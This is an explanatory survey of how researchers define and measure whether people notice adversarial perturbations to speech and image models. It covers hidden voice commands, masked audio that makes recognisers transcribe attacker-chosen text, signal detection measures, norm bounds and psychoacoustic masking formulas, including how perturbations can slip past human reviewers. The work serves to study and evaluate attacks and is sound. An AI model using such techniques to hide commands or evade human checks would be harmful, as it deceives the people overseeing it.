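# What humans cannot notice in adversarial inputs to AI systems, and how to define it

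## What does it mean for a person not to notice an altered input?

An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered so that an AI system gets it wrong or does what the attacker wants. Often a person who hears or sees the altered version finds nothing wrong with it. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) added faint sounds to audiobook recordings. In one recording, a reader speaks a sentence that begins "the more she is engaged in her proper duties". Lingvo, a speech recogniser of the time, transcribed the altered version as a sentence beginning "old will is a fine fellow but poor and helpless". The researchers altered a thousand recordings and got the transcription they wanted every time. When people heard clips one at a time and had to say whether there was any background noise, 23%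 said yes for the altered clips and 19% for the untouched ones.

Lingvo is an old system, but newer ones also make mistakes on altered audio. In *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026) mixed a spoken false answer into the soundtracks of videos and asked current models questions about the videos. Gemini 3.7 Flash chose the false answer 43% of the time, up from 10% without the added voice. However, everyone in their listening test noticed the voice at the volume they used.

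The clean clip, x, is the original recording. The perturbation, δ, is the change made to it, so the altered clip is x + δ. These definitions don't mention humans, and neither do the usual definitions of an adversarial input. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018), for example, defines an adversarial input as one that an adversary supplied.

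A threat model states what an attacker wants and can do, and who or what might notice. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide the attacker's side into goals, knowledge and capabilities, and argue that nobody can disprove a claim of safety without a stated threat model. Likewise, a test can refute the claim that "a person would not notice" only once somebody has said what noticing would consist of.

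### Decibels, signal-to-noise ratio and spectrograms

Decibels (dB) express a ratio. Ten decibels mean ten times the power, 20 dB a hundred times, and 30 dB a thousand times. A sound meter reading of 88 dB compares the sound with a fixed reference close to the quietest sound that people can hear. The signal-to-noise ratio is the level of the sound of interest minus the level of all other sound. In *Hidden Voice Commands*, Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016) played commands to phones at 88 dB against a background of 73 dB. The signal-to-noise ratio was therefore 15 dB, which means the commands had about thirty times the power of the background.

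Studies of adversarial audio calculate the signal-to-noise ratio by treating the perturbation as the noise. *TransferBreaker* (2026) sets this ratio at 27 dB, which leaves the perturbation with about one five-hundredth of the energy of the speech, and describes the result as a steady hiss that may be faintly audible in pauses. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) reported an average of −31 dB, which they likened to the difference between the background noise in a quiet room and a person talking. The two figures are not comparable, because Carlini and Wagner compared the highest peak of the perturbation with the highest peak of the recording, while *TransferBreaker* compares energy. Carlini and Wagner called their perturbations "nearly inaudible" and invited readers to listen. A year later, Qin and colleagues played listeners clips made by the same method, and 66% heard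 background noise.

A spectrogram is a picture of a recording, with time running across, frequency running upwards and brightness or colour showing energy. Software makes it by cutting the recording into short overlapping windows and measuring the energy at each frequency in each window. Qin and colleagues used windows of about an eighth of a second. A spectrogram is better for seeing where a perturbation sits than for deciding whether anyone will hear it. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) supports its claim of imperceptibility with spectrograms of a clean clip and its altered version, which have a correlation of 0.97. But a correlation averages over the whole picture, so it can stay high even when a hiss in one gap between words gives the clip away. The *TransferBreaker* clips scored 0.97 out of 1 on an automatic measure of intelligibility despite containing hiss.

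### Five meanings of "unnoticed"

Researchers use "imperceptible" and "unnoticed" for at least five different situations.

- Indistinguishable: the listener can play the clean clip next to the altered one and still hears no difference.
- Natural-sounding: the listener has only the altered clip, and it does not sound altered.
- Explained away: the listener hears something extra and takes it for ordinary noise, such as traffic or a bad line.
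- Not understood: the listener hears something odd but cannot make out the words or the command in it.
- Unattended: a listener could have noticed, but nobody was there, or attention was elsewhere.

The audiobook clips sounded natural, or nearly so, but listeners could often tell them from the originals. When the clips were played alone, the difference between 23% and 19% was small and not statistically significant. When each was played alongside the clean clip, listeners picked out the original 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Qin and colleagues had kept the perturbation below the level they estimated the speech would drown out, an effect called masking. When they also required the attack to work despite the echoes of a simulated room, 83% of listeners heard noise in a clip played on its own. That trade-off remains, and *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the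 Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) still describes attacks that work through a loudspeaker as typically detectable by human hearing.

People can hear a perturbation and still dismiss it as ordinary noise, and some recent work aims for this. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) states that it does not claim true imperceptibility, and compares its noise to that of a café or a street, where people follow speech without trouble. The test in *GhostPrefix* (2026) follows the same idea. Its twenty participants heard adversarial sounds shuffled in among traffic, alarms and door knocks, and the researchers told them that all the clips were normal recordings of everyday sounds. This instruction gave listeners an innocent explanation in advance. The test therefore suits an attacker who can count on such an explanation, but it provides little evidence about listeners who have reason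 to be suspicious.

The 2016 hidden commands fail all three meanings so far if the test is only whether people heard them, because they were loud and strange. But when paid transcribers wrote down what they heard, only one transcript in 377 had the meaning of the command, while the speech recogniser of the day got it right in 82 of 100 playings. The researchers then placed a hidden command between two phrases in an ordinary human voice. Only 24% of listeners tried to transcribe it, so most people seem to have taken it for noise.

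Whether a person understands a sound depends on the person as well as the sound. Carlini and colleagues also made a cruder version of "call 911" that they judged unintelligible, yet 94% of transcripts were correct. The phrase is common in the United States, where the transcribers lived, which may have helped. Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019), in *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, put samples of their hidden commands online but withheld the text, because a listener who already knows the words hears them at once.

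Chen and Ghadiyaram measured noticing and understanding separately, with sixteen participants. At one low volume, listeners noticed the added voice in 70% of ratings and understood every word in 4%. At that volume, the voice raised the share of questions on which one model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, gave the false answer to 32%, from 18% with the voice muted. At a fifth of that volume, listeners reported no voice in 77% of ratings, and the model's share of false answers was still slightly raised, at 22%. The 4% figure leaves out listeners who caught only half the sentence, though they may well have become suspicious.

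Attention also affects what people notice, and the best evidence for this comes from vision. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) had people judge which arm of a cross was longer. On one trial, a red line appeared at the same time, off to one side. Afterwards, 29% said they had noticed nothing unusual. When these people were told that there had been a line and made to choose a side, 64% chose correctly. So people can perceive something and still report that they noticed nothing, either because the impression was weak or because they were reluctant to say yes on the strength of it.

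### Sensitivity and response bias

That reluctance affects every percentage above. Qin and colleagues' listeners heard noise in 19% of clean clips in one round of tests and 6% in another, where the altered clips were noisier because they were designed to work when played in a room. The researchers think the obviously altered clips made the clean ones easier to recognise. Whether or not they are right, the share of people who say "altered" depends on how sure they need to be before saying so, as well as on what they hear.

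Signal detection theory separates the two. As Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set it out, each clip produces some amount of inner evidence, which varies from trial to trial even when the clip is the same. The listener says "altered" when the evidence passes a threshold of their own, the criterion. Saying "altered" to an altered clip is a hit, and saying it to a clean clip is a false alarm. Lowering the criterion brings more of both. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), measures how far apart the two kinds of clip lie on the listener's scale of evidence:

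d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. Response bias, the general tendency to give one answer rather than the other, is measured separately by c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]. A positive c means the listener leans towards answering "clean".

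Suppose two people each hear 100 altered clips and 100 clean ones.

| Listener | Hits | False alarms | z(hits) | z(false alarms) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50 | 16 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Trigger-happy | 84 | 50 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |

Both listeners tell altered clips from clean ones equally well. The one who is quicker to report an alteration has 34 more hits but also 34 more false alarms, and looks far better only if the false alarms are ignored. A study that plays only altered clips and counts how many people object cannot show whether those people hear the alteration well or are just quick to object.

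The formula also makes the audiobook results easier to compare. For the clips heard alone, 23% and 19% give a d′ of about 0.1, where 0 would mean that listeners could not tell altered clips from clean ones at all. For a choice between two clips, the formula changes to d′ = √2 × z(share correct), and 66% correct gives about 0.6. The room-proof clips, at 83% against 6%, give about 2.5. These values are rough because they pool the answers of many people, and because listeners who heard a clip alone judged whether it was noisy, which is not quite the same as judging whether someone had altered it. The formula also assumes that the evidence follows bell curves of equal width for clean and altered clips, an assumption that Stanislaw and Todorov warn is often doubtful.

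Nartker and colleagues could measure the bias in their own experiments because they included trials with no added object. In one experiment, 71% of people shown an extra object reported it, and 7% of those shown none also reported one. That gives a d′ of about 2 and a c of 0.45, which is a clear bias towards answering "no". If listeners have the same bias, just asking whether they noticed anything will underestimate what they can hear.

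### Who needs which meaning

An attacker needs people not to notice an altered input only in the weakest sense that lets the attack succeed. Gilmer and colleagues describe someone who streams a boxing match illegally and has to get past an automatic copyright filter. The viewers want to see the fight, so they will put up with odd cropping or any other change that leaves it watchable. In another of their cases, an advertisement or a voicemail carries a command for a voice assistant, and the people in the room must not grow suspicious. They have no clean version to compare, so the sound only needs to seem natural or be explained away. Hiding the command is useless if the assistant confirms the order aloud. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, goes further, arguing that an attacker can wait until no one is watching and that many systems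 handle far too much for anyone to watch.

Researchers who measure robustness have good reason to prefer the strictest meaning. If nobody can tell the altered clip from the clean one, the right answer cannot have changed, and a machine that changes its answer has made a mistake. But this test excludes most alterations. Borji objects that errors caused by perceptible changes matter just as much, and would include any change that leaves the correct answer the same. In their advice on evaluation, Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that tight numerical limits on changes match real threats poorly, but defend them as a minimum test, since a system that fails under small changes will almost certainly fail under realistic ones too. This seems right about machines, but it provides no estimate of what a person would notice.

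A reviewer who checks inputs to an AI system, during use or afterwards, usually has the altered clip but not the original to compare it with. For the audiobook clips, d′ was 0.6 with the original and 0.1 without it. Bias also matters, because every false alarm takes time and a reviewer who raises too many will learn to raise fewer. Stanislaw and Todorov mention factory inspectors who find fewer faulty items towards the end of a shift. The usual cause is a change in their criterion, not a loss of sensitivity, so remedies meant to sharpen their perception would not fix the problem.

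A reviewer who also has the machine's transcript is better able to notice an altered input, at least with speech. The reviewer doesn't need sharp hearing to see that a sentence about duties and leisure was transcribed as one about old Will. The transcript might even expose a hidden command, if Abdullah and colleagues are right that knowing the words is enough to hear them.

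## Does a small numerical change mean that nobody will notice?

Researchers who build adversarial inputs usually limit the numerical size of the perturbation and assume that people won't notice a small enough change. They seldom ask people whether they do. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, surveyed 32 papers on attacks against image classifiers and found that 27 measured the change by its numerical size. About a fifth of the 27 assumed without evidence that this measure matches human perception, half followed earlier papers, and the rest gave no reason.

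### Norms and decibels

A digital recording is a list of numbers called samples, and a digital picture is a list of pixel values. The perturbation δ is a list of differences, and a norm turns that list into a single number. For example, δ could have just three values: 3, 0 and −4.

- L0 counts the values that changed: 2.
- L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes: √(9 + 0 + 16) = 5.
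- L∞ is the largest single change, whatever its sign: 4.

L2 is the p = 2 case of the Lp norms, ‖δ‖p = (|δ₁|^p + |δ₂|^p + …)^(1/p). As p grows, the largest changes count for more, and in the limit, L∞, only the largest counts. A norm bound is a rule such as ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, which lets an attacker change every value, but none by more than ε.

In ordinary 16-bit audio, samples run from −32,768 to 32,767. According to *WaveGuard* (2021), a study of defences for speech recognisers, Carlini and Wagner allowed any sample to change by up to 100 (an L∞ of 100), and Qin and colleagues allowed up to 400. *WaveGuard* itself starts from 500 and calls that level "fairly perceptible", though 500 is only 1.5% of the largest possible sample and 2 dB more than 400.

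Audio researchers more often use the decibel measures described earlier. In symbols, the comparison of peaks by Carlini and Wagner is:

dBₓ(δ) = 20 log₁₀(max|δ| / max|x|)

The signal-to-noise ratio, with P for average power, is:

SNR = 10 log₁₀(P(x) / P(δ))

The first formula is a ratio of two L∞ norms, and the second is a ratio of two L2 norms. Decibels therefore adjust for the recording's loudness, but they carry no more information than the norms about when the perturbation occurs or at what frequencies.

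### Why researchers use norms

Researchers use simple numerical measures partly for speed. A program that searches for an adversarial input has to compare thousands of altered versions with the original, and nobody can show each one to a person, as Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019) point out in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*. Some measures designed to match human vision are slower to compute or awkward to use in such a search, according to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018).

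Norms also allow proofs. A norm bound defines an exact set of inputs, every x + δ with δ inside the limit, and researchers can prove for some neural networks that the answer stays the same across the whole set. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) describes such methods, though it also calls reliance on any single norm inadequate. Researchers would have to specify "all the changes that people would miss" before they could prove anything comparable about them.

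Small changes also let researchers reuse a picture's original label. To score a classifier on an altered picture, a researcher has to know what the picture now shows, and paying people to label every one is slow and expensive. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) describes this small-change set-up as a toy game that is good for basic research because it is clear and difficult, and adds that it should not be mainly about human perception. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which builds attacks for all three norms, also includes the caveat that no distance measure perfectly matches human judgements of similarity.

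So there are good reasons to use norms, but none of them is evidence about what people notice.

### A vowel and a pause

Suppose half of a recording is a vowel at 70 dB and the other half is a pause with room noise at 30 dB. A steady 35 dB hiss is added throughout. The hiss is 35 dB below the vowel, with about one three-thousandth of its power, but 5 dB above the room noise, with about three times its power. Nearly all the energy is in the vowel, so the recording averages 67 dB without the hiss, and the signal-to-noise ratio is 32 dB. If the pause were silent, the hiss would stand out even more, but the ratio would still be 32 dB.

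Whether a listener hears the hiss during the vowel depends partly on the hiss's frequencies (see the next section). During the pause, there is little other sound to mask it.

Vadillo and Santana (2020), in *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples*, looked for this problem in one-second recordings of spoken commands such as "yes" and "stop". For each word, they made perturbations meant to work on any recording of it. Earlier studies had treated peak distortion below −32 dB as acceptable. The average for each word was well below that limit, between −40 and −48 dB, and about 90% or more of the clips met it.

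Vadillo and Santana then split each clip into speech, defined as the continuous stretch holding 95% of the energy, and background, which was everything else. Almost every clip still passed within the speech. In the background, the clips still looked acceptable under the formula that compares peaks, but the great majority failed under the one that compares average sample sizes. By that second measure, the perturbation was less than 20 dB below the background in about half of the clips.

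Their web page of sound examples, also called *On the Human Evaluation of Audio Adversarial Examples*, gives both kinds of figure for ten clips. Five of the clips show how loosely the two figures are related.

| Standard figure, whole clip | Proposed figure, background only |
|---|---|
| −30 dB | −13 dB |
| −35 dB | −8 dB |
| −40 dB | −19 dB |
| −48 dB | −25 dB |
| −48 dB | −30 dB |

The perturbation in the second clip is 5 dB quieter than in the first by the standard figure, but 5 dB louder when measured in the background. The last two clips have the same standard figure but differ by 5 dB in the background.

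Eighteen people took the listening test, and each heard clips at only one loudness (quiet, medium or loud). They first heard twelve single clips, some clean and some altered. For each clip, they named the command and rated how natural it sounded, from 1 (clearly disturbed by an artificial sound) to 5 (clearly not). They then did six rounds of an ABX test. In each round, they heard a clean clip and its altered version in either order, then heard one of them again and said which of the two it was. A listener who guesses would be right 50% of the time on average.

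The perturbations hardly affected understanding. Listeners named the wrong command for 13 of 216 clips, and nine of those 13 were clean. But the altered clips sounded less natural overall, with 33% scoring 4 or 5, compared with 65.5% of clean ones. Among the quiet clips, 87% of the altered ones scored 1 or 2, compared with 15% of the clean ones, whereas among the loud clips the altered ones scored slightly better than the clean. Listeners also did better on the ABX test when the clips were quieter, answering correctly for 97.2% of quiet clips, 91.7% of medium ones and 55.6% of loud ones.

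Perturbations that easily met the usual standard were obvious to most listeners in two of the three groups. This is strong evidence against −32 dB as a cut-off, but weaker evidence against decibel measures in general. A given perturbation is a larger fraction of a quiet clip, so a relative measure would predict that listeners notice it most in quiet clips. The result for loud clips rests on only 36 answers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 38% to 72% correct, so listeners may have heard a difference fairly often there too. These perturbations also had to work on many recordings, which takes more distortion. Vadillo and Santana chose this harder case because they had first tried perturbations made for one recording at a time and judged those undoubtedly imperceptible.

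The published version, by Vadillo Jueguen and Santana Hermida (2022), has 36 listeners and reaches the same conclusion about the standard measures. Measuring speech and background separately is an improvement, but Vadillo says in the University of the Basque Country's *Seeking a way of preventing audio models for AI machine learning* (2021) that different kinds of audio will probably need different measures.

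### Tests with pictures

Image researchers have tested norms on more people and with a wider range of changes. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) recruited 399 people online and asked them to choose which of ten options each small picture showed. The pictures were handwritten digits for L0 and colour thumbnails of animals and vehicles for L2 and L∞. One group saw unaltered pictures, another saw pictures altered to fool only a machine, and a third saw pictures altered by about the same amount, measured by the same norm, to mislead people as well. The table gives the share of correct answers, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.

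| Size of the change | Untouched | Altered to fool the machine | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0: 4–5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2: 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞: 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

In the L0 row, two sets of digits had about the same L0, but one was as readable as the originals, while people misread nearly all of the other. A norm bound of this size therefore allows changes that are obvious to people. Sharif and colleagues add that published adversarial pictures may still be imperceptible, since the attackers were not trying to mislead people. They chose the L2 limit themselves because they found no accepted one in the literature.

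People can notice that a picture has changed long before they mistake a cat for a dog, so asking them to name objects is an insensitive test of noticing. Sen and colleagues instead measured the just noticeable difference, the smallest change that a person detects. They recruited 68 people and kept the 42 who passed all the attention checks. Each participant started from a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat, pressed an arrow key to strengthen a change step by step, and stopped when the picture first looked different from the original. The study used ten kinds of change, including scattered dots, solid rectangles and two patterns that fool machines.

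People noticed different kinds of change to a picture at different values of the same norm, so the norm alone does not determine whether they notice. For the cat, one rectangle became noticeable at a median L∞ of 35, on a scale of 0 to 255, and a larger rectangle at 12. For the macaw, a pattern made to fool a machine became noticeable at a median L2 of 1,049, and a change to every value in the picture at 4,402.

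Sen and colleagues also tested the whole family of p-norms at once by changing the red values of 288 pixels, all by the same amount a. Any p-norm of that change is a × 288^(1/p), wherever the pixels are. People stopped at a median a of 62 when the pixels were scattered over the cat picture, but at 37 when they were around the cat's eyes. No choice of p can account for that difference. The panda result was even odder. Changing a central square was noticeable sooner than changing the whole picture by the same amount per value, perhaps because the square had visible edges.

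Sen and colleagues found that the 3-norm came closer to a constant than the other measures they tried, including a standard index of structural similarity and a distance computed from a neural network's internal values. But the 3-norm still varied a good deal.

The results in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues, 2019) suggest that some norms match human judgement much better than others. Eighteen people in a laboratory saw 360 altered pictures, each beside its original, and rated the damage from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (imperceptible). L∞ had the lowest rank correlation with their ratings of all the measures, at 0.645, where 1 would be perfect agreement on the order. L2 reached 0.958, and only one of the fifteen specialised measures in the comparison did better, at 0.973. Another of the fifteen, the peak signal-to-noise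 ratio, is L2 converted to decibels, so it ranked the pictures the same way as L2.

Fezza and colleagues probably disagree with Sen and colleagues because the two studies chose different pictures. Fezza and colleagues used six attack methods at five strengths each, with changes ranging from invisible to severe enough to ruin the picture. Almost any measure that grows with strength will put such pictures in roughly the right order. Sen and colleagues compared very different kinds of change at the point where people begin to notice them. L2 seems to be a reasonable guide to which of two similar perturbations is worse, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular perturbation is noticeable, which is what a cut-off is meant to determine.

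### Large but unnoticed, small but meaningful

A norm can also be large when nobody notices a change. Sharif and colleagues give figures for two thumbnails that earlier researchers had shifted and rotated just enough to fool a classifier. The pictures still looked much the same, but in each, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values had changed, and at least one had moved by 87% of the full range. The L2 norm of each change was at least 15.8, so an L2 limit of 6 would exclude both pictures.

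Large numerical changes can also go unnoticed in sound. Delaying a steady 500 Hz tone by one millisecond puts every peak where there used to be a trough. The difference between the two recordings then has twice the amplitude of the tone, so the perturbation is 6 dB above the original recording. No listener would hear the delay.

In the opposite case, a small change alters the meaning. Muting a fifth of a second in a ten-second recording changes at most 2% of the samples but may remove the word "not". Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied changes of this type in handwritten digits. In what they call an invariance-based adversarial example, the meaning changes but the machine's answer stays the same, which is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial input.

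In one experiment, researchers altered images of digits within an L∞ limit of 0.4 and had 40 people label them. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit. The success rate was 37% for digits altered by a program and 88% for those that one of the researchers altered by hand. The researchers then tested a classifier with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of the standard test digits, no change within that limit could make its answer wrong. On the program's digits, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the people only 63% of the time. On the handmade ones, it agreed with the people 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it relied on the assumption that no change within the limit turns one digit into another.

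A change of 0.4 is 40% of the way from black to white, which is hard to miss, so the digit examples are better evidence about whether a change alters an image's meaning than about whether people notice it. Limits for photographs are normally much tighter. But Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which a change of 16 steps out of 255, about 6%, could be enough to make a picture of a cat look like a shower curtain print, while random noise of the same size was meaningless.

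Choosing a better limit doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that the smallest change that turns a particular 3 into a 5 has size 0.3. A classifier that is stable only up to 0.3 may still fail on larger changes that leave the digit a 3, such as a slight shift, while one that is stable well beyond 0.3 will still label the digit a 3 after it has become a 5. Tramèr and colleagues also prove that finding a distance without this defect is as hard as solving the original task. If some distance always placed a 3 closer to every other 3 than to any 5, and did the same for all digits, anyone could classify a new digit perfectly by finding the nearest labelled example. Their proof is about distances that respect meaning. Predicting only whether people will notice a change could be easier, and learned perceptual metrics, covered in a later section, are designed for something closer to that.

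### Norm bounds as a minimum test

The best defence of norm bounds is Carlini and colleagues' argument, mentioned earlier, that a system failing under tiny changes will almost certainly fail under realistic ones. Norm bounds are also worth keeping because they provide a test that is easy to state and still hard to pass. *Position* (2025), which argues that research on attacks against language models has stalled, describes robustness to norm-bounded changes as a toy problem that remains largely unsolved.

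Gilmer and colleagues object that researchers proposed the toy problem hoping its solutions would carry over to other threats, but by 2018 the best solutions seemed not to. Tramèr and colleagues go further and argue that training a system to pass the minimum test can do harm. When changes within an L∞ limit of 0.3 made people read a digit differently, an undefended classifier agreed with the people 33% of the time, while two classifiers designed to withstand L∞ changes never did. The minimum test therefore makes sense only if the limit is small enough to preserve the input's meaning, and someone has to check with people that it is.

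Some researchers treat a norm bound as a guarantee that nobody will notice a change, although a minimum test for machines is no evidence of what people would miss. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) altered harmless pictures so that automatic safety filters rejected them, with a success rate of 84%. They set a small L∞ limit, which they say ensures that the altered picture is "visually indistinguishable" from the original. In their scenario, the attacker posts the pictures online for other people to download and reuse. Those people never see the originals, so the altered pictures would only need to look natural.

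Current audio research is more mixed. According to their own papers, two of the 2026 attacks described earlier may be audible to listeners. Schwarzer, Thomas and colleagues, who attacked software that removes noise from speech, used a model of hearing to place the perturbation and then ran an ABX test. They report that the added noise was generally imperceptible, though this varied between listeners and clips.

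## What does the ear mask, and how well do models predict it?

Norm bounds don't account for masking, in which one sound (the masker) drowns out another. A masking model uses the clean clip to calculate how loud an added sound can be at each frequency and moment before people hear it. Some researchers use that level, the masking threshold, instead of a norm bound.

These models cover energetic masking, in which two sounds excite the same part of the inner ear at about the same time. They don't cover informational masking, in which people fail to pick out a sound even though the ear registers it clearly.

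### The threshold in quiet and the critical band

Even in silence, a sound has to reach a certain level before anyone hears it. To find this threshold in quiet, researchers play pure tones at many frequencies and record the lowest level that people can hear, as *An Efficient and Perceptually Motivated Auditory Neural Encoding and Decoding Algorithm* describes. Qin and colleagues use a standard formula for the result. With the frequency f in kHz, it is:

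A(f) = 3.64 f^−0.8 − 6.5 exp(−0.6 (f − 3.3)²) + 0.001 f⁴

The formula gives 23 dB at 100 Hz, 3 dB at 1 kHz, −5 dB (below the decibel scale's reference level) at 3.3 kHz and 51 dB at 15 kHz. So people hear best at a few kilohertz, and deep or very high sounds need much more power to be heard.

The inner ear sorts sound by frequency. Sound travels as a wave along a membrane inside the cochlea, a coiled tube filled with fluid. High frequencies move the membrane most near the entrance, and low frequencies near the far end. Each place on the membrane acts as a filter that responds to a small range of frequencies, and the filter's width is called the critical band. Harvey Fletcher, who introduced the idea in 1933, played a tone in the middle of a band of noise and made the band wider. At first, the extra noise made the tone harder to hear. Beyond a certain width, the added noise made no difference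 because it fell outside the filter that responds to the tone.

The Bark scale measures frequency in critical bands, of which there are 24 between 20 Hz and 16 kHz. With f again in kHz:

b(f) = 13 arctan(0.76 f) + 3.5 arctan((f / 7.5)²)

According to this formula, one Bark covers about 100 Hz around 200 Hz, 160 Hz around 1 kHz and 700 Hz around 4 kHz. Two tones 200 Hz apart are therefore in different critical bands near 1 kHz but can share one near 4 kHz.

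The simplest theory of masking, the power spectrum model, follows from these filters. In this model, whether people hear a tone in noise depends mainly on the ratio of tone to noise in the filter centred on the tone, as Egger, Dau and Epp (2019) explain in *Supra-threshold perception and neural representation of tones presented in noise*.

### What masks what

The amount of masking is a sound's hearing threshold with the masker playing minus its threshold in quiet. It is greatest when the two sounds play together and have similar frequencies. Masking also spreads to other frequencies, further upwards than downwards, and the upward spread grows as the masker gets louder. It spreads further upwards partly because a low-frequency wave passes through the cochlea's high-frequency region on its way to the far end and disturbs it, whereas a high-frequency wave dies out near the entrance.

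Noise masks better than tones do. *Automatic Minimisation of Masking in Multitrack Audio using Subgroups* (2018) gives the values in one of the MPEG standards, the family that includes MP3. A noise hides a tone in the same band if the tone is at least 6 dB weaker, but a tone hides a noise only if the noise is at least 29 dB weaker. The usual explanation is that noise fluctuates, so a faint steady tone changes it very little. A pure tone is steady, so added noise makes it rough and a second tone close by makes it beat. Vowels consist largely of tone-like components and an "s" is mostly noise, so an "s" should mask better than a vowel at the same level.

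A sound can also hide another that comes just after it (forward masking) or just before it (backward masking). Forward masking lasts about a tenth of a second, and backward masking about a fiftieth. Forward masking has at least two causes, according to *Behavioral Measures of Cochlear Gain Reduction Depend on Precursor Frequency*: nerve activity that continues after the masker stops, and a temporary drop in the cochlea's amplification.

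Masking depends heavily on how long the masker lasts. A long vowel can cover a perturbation for some time after the vowel ends, but a click covers almost nothing except what coincides with it. *Auditory Time-Frequency Masking for Spectrally and Temporally Maximally-Compact Stimuli* (Necciari, Laback and colleagues, 2016) measured masking between two bursts of about 10 milliseconds each, with the masker at 4 kHz and 60 dB above the listeners' threshold in quiet. When the second burst started 5 milliseconds after the masker instead of with it, masking at nearby frequencies dropped by 20 to 40 dB. With delays of more than 10 milliseconds, masking was generally below 10 dB. A pilot experiment found very little backward masking.

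### How to calculate a masking threshold

Audio coders such as MP3 save space by storing sound less precisely, which adds noise. They use a masking model to put most of that noise where the music will cover it. Researchers who study adversarial audio adopted the same kind of calculation. Qin and colleagues describe a four-step version in their appendix.

1. Calculate a spectrum for each window of 2,048 samples (an eighth of a second), as in a spectrogram. A new window starts every 512 samples. A sound file contains only relative levels, so the researchers shift the spectrum to put its loudest component at 96 dB.
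2. Choose the maskers. A peak in the spectrum counts as a masker if it is above the threshold in quiet and is the highest point within half a Bark. Its level, L, includes the power at the frequencies immediately on either side.
3. Work out how much each masker hides at other frequencies, using an offset and two slopes.
4. Add up the thresholds from all the maskers and the threshold in quiet, as powers, and convert the total back to decibels.

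In the third step, b is the masker's position in Bark and Δ is the distance from the masker to the frequency in question, which is positive for higher frequencies. The threshold T that the masker produces there is:

T = L − 6.025 − 0.275 b + S

S = 27 Δ for frequencies at or below the masker

S = (−27 + 0.37 max(L − 40, 0)) Δ for frequencies above it

So the threshold falls by 27 dB per Bark below the masker's frequency, whatever the masker's level. Above that frequency, it falls more slowly once L exceeds 40 dB, which is how the formula represents the upward spread of masking.

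A 70 dB tone at 1 kHz is at 8.51 Bark. At the tone's own frequency, the masking threshold is 70 − 6.025 − 0.275 × 8.51 = 61.6 dB. A frequency of 1.2 kHz is 1.19 Bark higher. The slope above the tone is −27 + 0.37 × 30 = −15.9 dB per Bark, so the threshold drops by 18.9 dB, to 42.7 dB. A frequency of 800 Hz is 1.37 Bark lower, and the steeper slope below the tone lowers the threshold by 37.0 dB, to 24.7 dB. The threshold in quiet is 3 or 4 dB at these frequencies, and adding it changes the totals by less than a tenth of a decibel.

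The table gives the thresholds for this tone and for a quieter and a louder one.

| Level of the 1 kHz tone | Threshold at 800 Hz | At 1 kHz | At 1.2 kHz | At 2 kHz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 dB | 7 dB | 42 dB | 14 dB | 0 dB |
| 70 dB | 25 dB | 62 dB | 43 dB | 0 dB |
| 90 dB | 45 dB | 82 dB | 72 dB | 43 dB |

When the tone goes from 70 to 90 dB, the threshold rises by the same 20 dB at 800 Hz, but by 29 dB at 1.2 kHz and 43 dB at 2 kHz. For the two quieter tones, the 0 dB at 2 kHz is the threshold in quiet.

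Qin and colleagues treat every masker as a tone, which leaves a safety margin because tones mask less than noise. The MPEG calculation in *Automatic Minimisation of Masking in Multitrack Audio using Subgroups* instead estimates how tone-like each part of the sound is and picks an offset between 6 and 29 dB. It also uses the thresholds of the two preceding windows, whereas Qin and colleagues calculate each window separately.

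The two calculations can disagree widely. For noise around a 70 dB tone, the 29 dB offset limits the total noise in the critical band to 41 dB. Qin and colleagues check each frequency separately. In recordings with 16,000 samples a second, their spectrum has about twenty frequencies per critical band near 1 kHz. Noise exactly at their threshold at all twenty would add up to about 70 dB, the same level as the tone. People would very likely hear it, because the ear combines the power within a band. Their per-frequency rule is therefore much looser for a perturbation spread over many frequencies than for a single added tone.

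### Two definitions of inaudible

Qin and colleagues turn the threshold into a penalty. If p(k) is the level of the perturbation at frequency k and θ(k) is the threshold there, the penalty for a window is the average over all frequencies of:

max(p(k) − θ(k), 0)

A perturbation counts as inaudible when the penalty is zero, meaning it is at or below the threshold at every frequency in every window. Any excess adds to the penalty, and falling further below the threshold does not reduce it. There is no separate limit on the largest sample value.

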